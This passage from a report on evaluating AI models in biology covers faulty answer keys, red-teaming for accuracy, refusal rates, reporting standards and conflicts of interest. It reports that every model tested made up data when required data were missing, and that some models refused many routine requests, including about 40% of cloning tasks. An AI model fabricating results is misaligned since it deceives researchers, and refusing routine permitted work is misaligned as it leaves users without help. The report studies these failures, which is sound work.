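This filter can greatly increase the share of faulty answers. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer. A model answers 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly, so the filter removes 760 of them and keeps 190. On the 50 faulty questions, the model's answer never matches the official one, even when the model is right, so all 50 stay. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21% (50 of 240).

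Before FutureHouse's review, the makers had invited the public to report errors, and Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the test, offered rewards for finding major ones. After the review, the makers ran their own check of questions in biology, chemistry and health and found that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers. They noted that the rate would be 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to count. Much of the difference between their estimate and FutureHouse's may therefore come from how many experts have to object. An answer that conflicts with a paper may also be correct, because the paper may be mistaken.

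FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted, and the makers later issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions.

A faulty answer key lowers the highest score an honest expert can get. If 20 of 100 official answers are wrong, someone who knows all the right answers scores 80. The faulty key also narrows the gaps between models' scores. A model that is right 90% of the time would score about 72 and one that is right 70% of the time about 56, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 16. A model may also gain points by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the question. A score well above 80 would be a warning sign, because the model would have to be matching wrong answers, perhaps from memory.

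### Red-teaming for accuracy

Red-teamers try to make a model fail. For testing accuracy, the best ones are probably specialists, because they know which species people confuse and which textbook claims are out of date. They look for overconfidence, missing caveats and invented references, and they follow up on any weakness they find. If a model confuses two genera of snail, for example, a specialist might check whether it also attributes the diet and lifespan of one to the other.

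Some researchers have turned such probes into fixed tests, such as Münch and colleagues' invented bacteria and Diks and colleagues' swapped labels. SciIntegrity-Bench, by Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), tests whether AI systems remain honest when a research task goes wrong. Gulluoglu and colleagues report that 34.2% of its 231 runs across seven models had integrity problems. When the necessary data were missing, every model made up data instead of saying that the analysis was impossible.

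This is a serious failure, but the 34.2% rate depends on the situations the testers chose. It does not measure how often agents fabricate data in ordinary research, where most biologists who ask for an analysis supply the data.

*Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* reports that invented references have become less common in some tools, including ChatGPT, but remain a cause for concern. Checking whether a reference exists is easy, but checking whether it supports the claim takes longer because someone has to read the paper.

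Published outside tests of new models in biology seem to focus on misuse rather than everyday accuracy. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* is typical. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any model SecureBio had previously tested on three of its four knowledge benchmarks. This is good evidence that the model knows a lot of specialised biology, but it does not show whether the model warns users when it is unsure. OpenAI also turned off its content filters for these tests, so the scores are for a version of the model that ordinary users do not get.

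### Cost and sample size

Audits take a lot of expert time. Mitchener and colleagues assume elsewhere in their paper that an expert needs two hours for one data analysis. At that rate, repeating an analysis for each of the 55 data statements would take 110 hours. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many statements. *Agentic genomics* argues that checking has become the bottleneck, because agents produce results far faster than people can review them.

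AI could take over some of the checking, but early results were poor. Gulluoglu and colleagues cite SPOT, a 2025 test in which models looked for known errors in published papers. The best model found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of its error reports were correct. Current models are probably much better at this, though an AI auditor may miss the same kinds of errors as the model it checks.

Red-teaming can take less work than a random audit, since a single clear failure disproves a claim that a model never invents data. However, only a random sample gives an error rate. If an auditor checks 100 randomly chosen answers and finds no serious error, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 3%. If a red-teamer makes 100 attempts and succeeds in ten, the rate for ordinary users could be far below 10%, or it could be higher if the red-teamer overlooked a weakness that ordinary questions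 expose.

Red-teaming and expert audits work best in sequence. Red-teamers can discover a type of error, and auditors can then look for it in a random sample of ordinary work.

### Refusing legitimate questions

A model can also fail by declining to answer a reasonable question. SecureBio tested a pre-release model on two biology tests and compared it with Opus 4 and GPT-5.4. Those two models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions, but scored higher than the pre-release model on the questions they answered.

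As in the cloning tests, refusals make such scores difficult to compare. A score that counts refusals as errors better reflects how often a user gets a correct answer, while a score on the answered questions alone is a better measure of the model's knowledge. But the latter may overstate that knowledge, because the refused questions may be harder than the others.

SecureBio's tests concern biosecurity, so developers may intend some of these refusals. GPT-5.2 refused about 40% of cloning tasks and Gemini 4 Argon refused 21%, which is clearer evidence of a problem because cloning is routine laboratory work.

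These figures don't measure how often assistants refuse biologists' everyday questions. To estimate that rate, a developer would need to take a random sample of real requests and have experts decide which were legitimate. The rate probably varies a lot between fields. A biologist asking about the shells of freshwater snails may never see a refusal, while a colleague studying the parasites those snails carry may see many.

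## How developers and researchers report the limits

Suppose the snail biologist reads that a new model scores 60% on a biology benchmark and wonders how much to trust the score. To find its weaknesses, she may have to check the limitations section of a paper, the developer's system card, a live leaderboard, and any reanalysis by outsiders.

### Where the limits appear

Limitations sections cover what a test leaves out much more fully than how wrong its numbers might be. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that LifeSciBench doesn't measure how AI affects real research programmes, but their limitations section doesn't mention the missing human baseline or the accuracy of the marking. *BixBench3* notes that its agents don't have to decide which analyses are worth doing, but its limitations section doesn't mention that each model attempted each task only once. Uryu discusses the choice of prompts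 and species in the Red List study but not the contradictory figures for threats and countries.

Some caveats are easy to miss. Laurent and colleagues explain in a figure caption of the LABBench2 paper that GPT-5.2 Pro's scores on tasks with files are artificially low because its interface did not accept the right file types. A reader who saw only the scores could conclude that the model is bad at reading sequence files.

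System cards are released with the model, so they are often the earliest source. They cover many tests but may give little detail on each. For example, Google DeepMind's document for Gemini 3.7 Flash gives only a total score for LABBench2, so a biologist cannot tell from it whether the model works well with databases. The biology coverage in system cards is mostly about misuse.

Leaderboards make models easy to compare, but they can be out of date. For example, Edison Scientific's LABBench2 leaderboard does not include the much higher totals that Google DeepMind published in August.

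Outsiders sometimes find problems that the original testers missed, as FutureHouse did with the answers to Humanity's Last Exam. They can also point out that a developer's tests are getting old. MCNAIR, an outside group, reviewed how Anthropic had assessed the chemical and biological risks of Claude Mythos 5.1. As far as the group knew, Anthropic had introduced its newest automated test for the higher of its risk levels in May 2026, with an earlier model. The group urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties. Reviewers can make this kind of criticism from published documents alone, but they usually also need the model's answers to find a wrong score.

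### What a reader needs to interpret a score

In its plan for a working group on biological tests (2026), NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, defines a result as the performance of a specified AI system under a specified procedure. By this definition, a score of 60% means little unless the reader knows which system was tested and what procedure was used.

A model's name may not be enough to specify the system tested. In June and September 2026, OpenAI published different GeneBench-Pro scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, and readers cannot tell from the name whether the model, its settings or the questions had changed. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic tests of AI, notes that new versions usually appear within weeks, which makes results hard to reproduce. It proposes VERSIO-AI, a reporting framework for published claims in any discipline about what models can do.

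Readers also need to know which tools the model had, since tools made a large difference on LABBench2. The number of runs matters most when there are few tasks. Uryu's models gave one answer per species, but luck hardly affects an average over almost 22,000 species. BixBench3 has only 20 tasks, so one lucky or unlucky run can change a model's rank. Neither study shows whether a model would give the same result twice.

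When people or LLM judges mark the answers, readers need to know how often the markers agree and how often they would agree by chance. If two markers each failed 80% of answers at random, they would still agree on 68% of them (0.8² + 0.2²), so 90% agreement is only about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The remaining details are the pass threshold, a human comparison, who built the test, and what the testers withheld. The table shows what the four papers report.

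| | Red List study | LABBench2 | LifeSciBench | BixBench3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and date | Five named models, August 2025 | Named models, no test date | Five named models, no test date | 13 exact model names with settings, no test date |
| Tools | None | Results with and without tools | Web browsing; file access depended on the model's interface | Code and restricted web access |
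| Runs per task | One | Not stated | More than one, number not stated | One |
| Pass threshold | Exact match for status, partial credit elsewhere | Right or wrong | 70% of the points | File score of 0.80 |
| Human comparison | None | None | None | None |
| Agreement between markers | Not needed, as a program compares answers with the Red List | Not stated | Checked, but no figures given | Correlation of 0.76 between program and experts on 25 files |
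| Who built the test | A university researcher | Mostly Edison Scientific | OpenAI and Tacit Labs | Edison Scientific |
| Withheld | The models' answers | Nothing stated; questions and code are public | Some material, amount not stated | Nothing stated; data and code are public |

None of the four papers compares models with humans, which is their most serious gap. A biologist deciding whether to ask a model or a colleague cannot tell from their results which would make fewer mistakes.

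BixBench3 gives the most complete account of how its models were run, including the time limit, the amount of reasoning and the software around each model. LifeSciBench gives the weakest account. Liu and colleagues describe in detail how experts wrote and reviewed the tasks, but explain much less about how they ran the models and marked the answers.

The entry for tools in the Red List study needs a caveat because Uryu is inconsistent about whether Grok 3 could search the web. He states in the methods that web search was off, but in the limitations section he refers to the model's real-time search as one of the differences between systems. Search was probably off, since Grok 3 did not do significantly better overall than Claude Sonnet 4, and with access to the Red List it should have done far better.

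### When a developer tests its own models

Liu and colleagues disclose that OpenAI developed both LifeSciBench and some of the models tested, and say readers should bear this in mind. The disclosure is clear, but readers can't tell from it how much the conflict of interest affected the scores.

A developer that tests its own models can favour them without being dishonest. It chooses the tasks, the criteria, the pass mark and the competitors, and it knows how to set up its own systems better than anyone else's. A company that builds both a drug discovery model and a drug discovery test will probably base them on the same idea of good work.

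The LifeSciBench results don't look strongly biased towards OpenAI's models. OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.5, scored only slightly higher on average than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The lead of GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised model, is harder to interpret because the comparison includes no specialised model from another company. It also includes no Claude model.

Another problem is selective reporting. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite cases in which companies tested several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, or compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. Suppose a developer has five versions of a model, each of which would get 60% right in the long run, and tests them all on the same 100 questions. If their scores vary independently, the best of the five will average about 66%. Publishing only that score would overstate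 the model's accuracy by about six points. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting tests, therefore includes a question about whether testers ran earlier versions and left out the results.

A company can have an interest in a benchmark's results even if it doesn't test its own products. The BixBench3 team declare that they all worked for Edison Scientific, which sells research agents. None of the 13 models tested was Edison's, so the company had no obvious favourite. However, the team suggest that agents might do better with a "world model" and cite Kosmos, Edison's own system, as an example. They may well be right, but they did not run Kosmos on the benchmark. The LABBench2 paper's statement of competing interests covers only two researchers' outside work, which includes consulting for Anthropic, whose models were among those tested. Readers have to infer the Edison employees'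 interest from their affiliations.

Outside experts who mark answers without knowing which model wrote them are less able to favour a developer's model, although they may still recognise its style. Blind marking doesn't correct bias in the choice of tasks or criteria. Liu and colleagues had independent experts mark a sample of answers, so publishing the level of agreement would be an easy improvement.

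A hidden test set held by an outside organisation limits contamination and stops a developer from adjusting the criteria to suit its model. But if the tester uses the model through the developer's service, the questions pass through the developer's computers, so the tester also needs an agreement about how the developer may use them. SecureBio forbids developers to train on its tests and gives them only summary statistics. It also publishes its own reports on some models.

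Even when test questions are hidden, a developer who can submit many versions can still pick the luckiest, so the number of attempts must also be limited. If the developer itself keeps the questions secret, outsiders cannot check them and gain no protection in return.

### Material withheld for safety

Some biological test questions could help someone cause harm, either because the answer is dangerous or because the question draws attention to a dangerous idea. A detailed account of where a model succeeds could also show people with bad intentions what to use it for. Testers also have reason to keep questions private because published ones may end up in training data.

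Liu and colleagues excluded or restricted material that could create biological safety risks. They say licensing, privacy and proprietary information may also limit what they release, but they don't report how many tasks each reason affects. The preprint shows six of the 750 tasks. Any tasks they excluded altogether don't count towards the scores, so the scores provide no evidence about those areas of biology.

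Keeping a test private makes its results harder to reproduce and prevents outsiders from checking the answer key. FutureHouse could find wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam only because it had the questions and official answers. A private test may contain just as many errors.

Readers may not know what kind of ability a private test measures. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, which includes a private test of 33 questions related to biological weapons. Readers cannot tell whether the questions require recalling facts or planning. With so few questions, a score of 50% would also have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

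The Red List study shows that withholding material causes the same problems when the reason is not safety. Uryu published the code but not the models' answers, which contain data owned by the IUCN. With those answers, a reader could probably tell within an hour whether the contradictory country and threat scores come from the marking or from a mistake in the write-up. Other researchers could rerun the code, but only while the companies still offer the models.

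*Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is one of several compromises between full publication and secrecy. It sorts information into three levels. The public gets example tasks, the models tested, the method of analysis, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks also get detailed methods and results. Only a much smaller group sees private datasets and a model's specific weaknesses.

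McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that party. Readers would still have to trust the third party, but would no longer rely on the developer alone.

A summary can be informative if it gives the test conditions. SecureBio reports that it had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filters on biological content turned off, and that the model beat all the expert scores on its knowledge tests. Readers can tell from these conditions that the scores might not apply to the released model.

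Evaluation Cards also mentions technical methods. A tester can publish a cryptographic hash of the questions, which is a short code computed from their text that reveals nothing about them. If the tester later shows the questions to an auditor, the auditor can recompute the code to confirm that nobody has changed the questions. Testers can also put a canary, a unique string of characters, in their files. Developers can then filter any document containing the string out of their training data, and a model that can reproduce it was probably trained on the files. Neither method checks whether the answers are right.

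Most everyday biology questions, such as when a snail breeds, pose little risk. Safety is therefore a good reason to withhold some of a benchmark's questions, but seldom all of them. Developers could publish the harmless questions and report the score on them separately.

### What STREAM asks for

STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts, is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities in system cards. Its checklist has 28 questions in six groups:

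| Group | Examples of what a report should include |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The ability tested, an example question, and the scores that would raise or remove concern |
| Construction and marking | The number of questions, how experts set the criteria, and how well markers agree |
| How the model ran | The exact version, the safeguards in place, and the instructions and tools |
| Performance | Average or best scores, the number of runs, and the uncertainty |
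| Baseline | How people scored, who they were, and how their test differed from the model's |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, and any disagreements |

Some of STREAM's questions are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking, so at most about 23 apply to a given test. Because STREAM rates only the reporting, a poor test can get full marks if the developer describes it completely.

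Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for another test. The Claude Opus 4 report's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report's best was 5 of 19.

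Developers could improve their reports a lot by adopting each other's practices. Each of 16 criteria was met at least partly by at least one report for some test. The Gemini report gave confidence intervals for a laboratory troubleshooting test but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no confidence intervals. No report met any of the seven other criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of how the testers got the model to perform, or the specific results that would have changed its conclusion.

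The troubleshooting test also shows why reports need to explain a test's answer format. In OpenAI's version, the model had to choose one correct option, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later required models to select every correct option, and o3 then scored 44% against 35% for o1. SecureBio's recommended method came out after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. The two versions also had slightly different questions, but the stricter format probably explains most of the nine-point gap between the models, because the easier one may have left little room for o3 to improve.

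Comparisons with human scores can also mislead. Reed and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results with expert scores and concluded that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was roughly level on the others. They note that on the troubleshooting test, the experts had to select all the correct options while the model chose only one. The experts' task was harder, so that comparison makes the model look better than it was.

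Reed and colleagues chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so the average report was probably worse. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and some of their ratings required judgement, although they asked the companies to comment before finalising them. The researchers have the impression that reports are becoming more detailed, but three reports from 2025 are weak evidence about system cards in late 2026. McCaslin and colleagues intended to update STREAM, but they do not seem to have published a revision in 2026.

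Much of STREAM would also work for tests of everyday accuracy, but readers should watch for a different bias. A developer looks good when its model scores low on a test of dangerous abilities, so the concern there is that the testers did not try hard enough to get the best out of the model. Tests of usefulness reward high scores, which gives testers a reason to try harder with their own model than with its competitors. A full account of the settings helps in both cases.

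It would also help if developers said before testing what result would change their conclusion. For example, a developer could state that it will not recommend a model for unsupervised gene annotation if more than 2% of the labels are wrong. The developer would then find it harder to explain away a 5% error rate.

STREAM's checklist has no questions about conflicts of interest or about how scores vary between organisms or topics, which are notable gaps for a biologist. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which is advice from the Canadian government, partly fills the second gap by asking testers to state which uses a test is meant to inform. The snail biologist would know not to rely on LifeSciBench if it came with a statement that it is mainly a guide to drug discovery.

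### Results that go out of date

A paper's scores stay fixed while the models change. Uryu tested models in August 2025, and a reader in December 2026 may be using none of them. A live leaderboard can add new models, and the BixBench3 team plan to do so on Edison's website. But if a leaderboard replaces old figures with new ones, nobody can check claims based on the old ones.

Münch and colleagues use a versioned server for their results on microbial traits, which lets them add new models and corrections while papers that cite an earlier version still refer to a definite set of results. In September 2026, researchers including some at the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) published benchmarking recommendations that are also relevant to this problem. The recommendations cover biological foundation models in general, including models trained on DNA sequences or cell measurements,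 so some of the advice may not suit LLM assistants.

The answer key needs a version number as well, because biological facts and names change. If the IUCN moves a snail from Vulnerable to Endangered, an unchanged model that still answers "Vulnerable" will now be wrong. A newer model might then appear better only because it was trained on more recent text.

Testers can separate the two effects by running an old model on the new answer key. This is easiest with open-weight models, which a laboratory can store and run indefinitely. Two of Uryu's five models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, are open-weight. If someone repeated the study with the same questions and settings but a newer Red List, any substantial change in these models' scores would have to come from the answer key.
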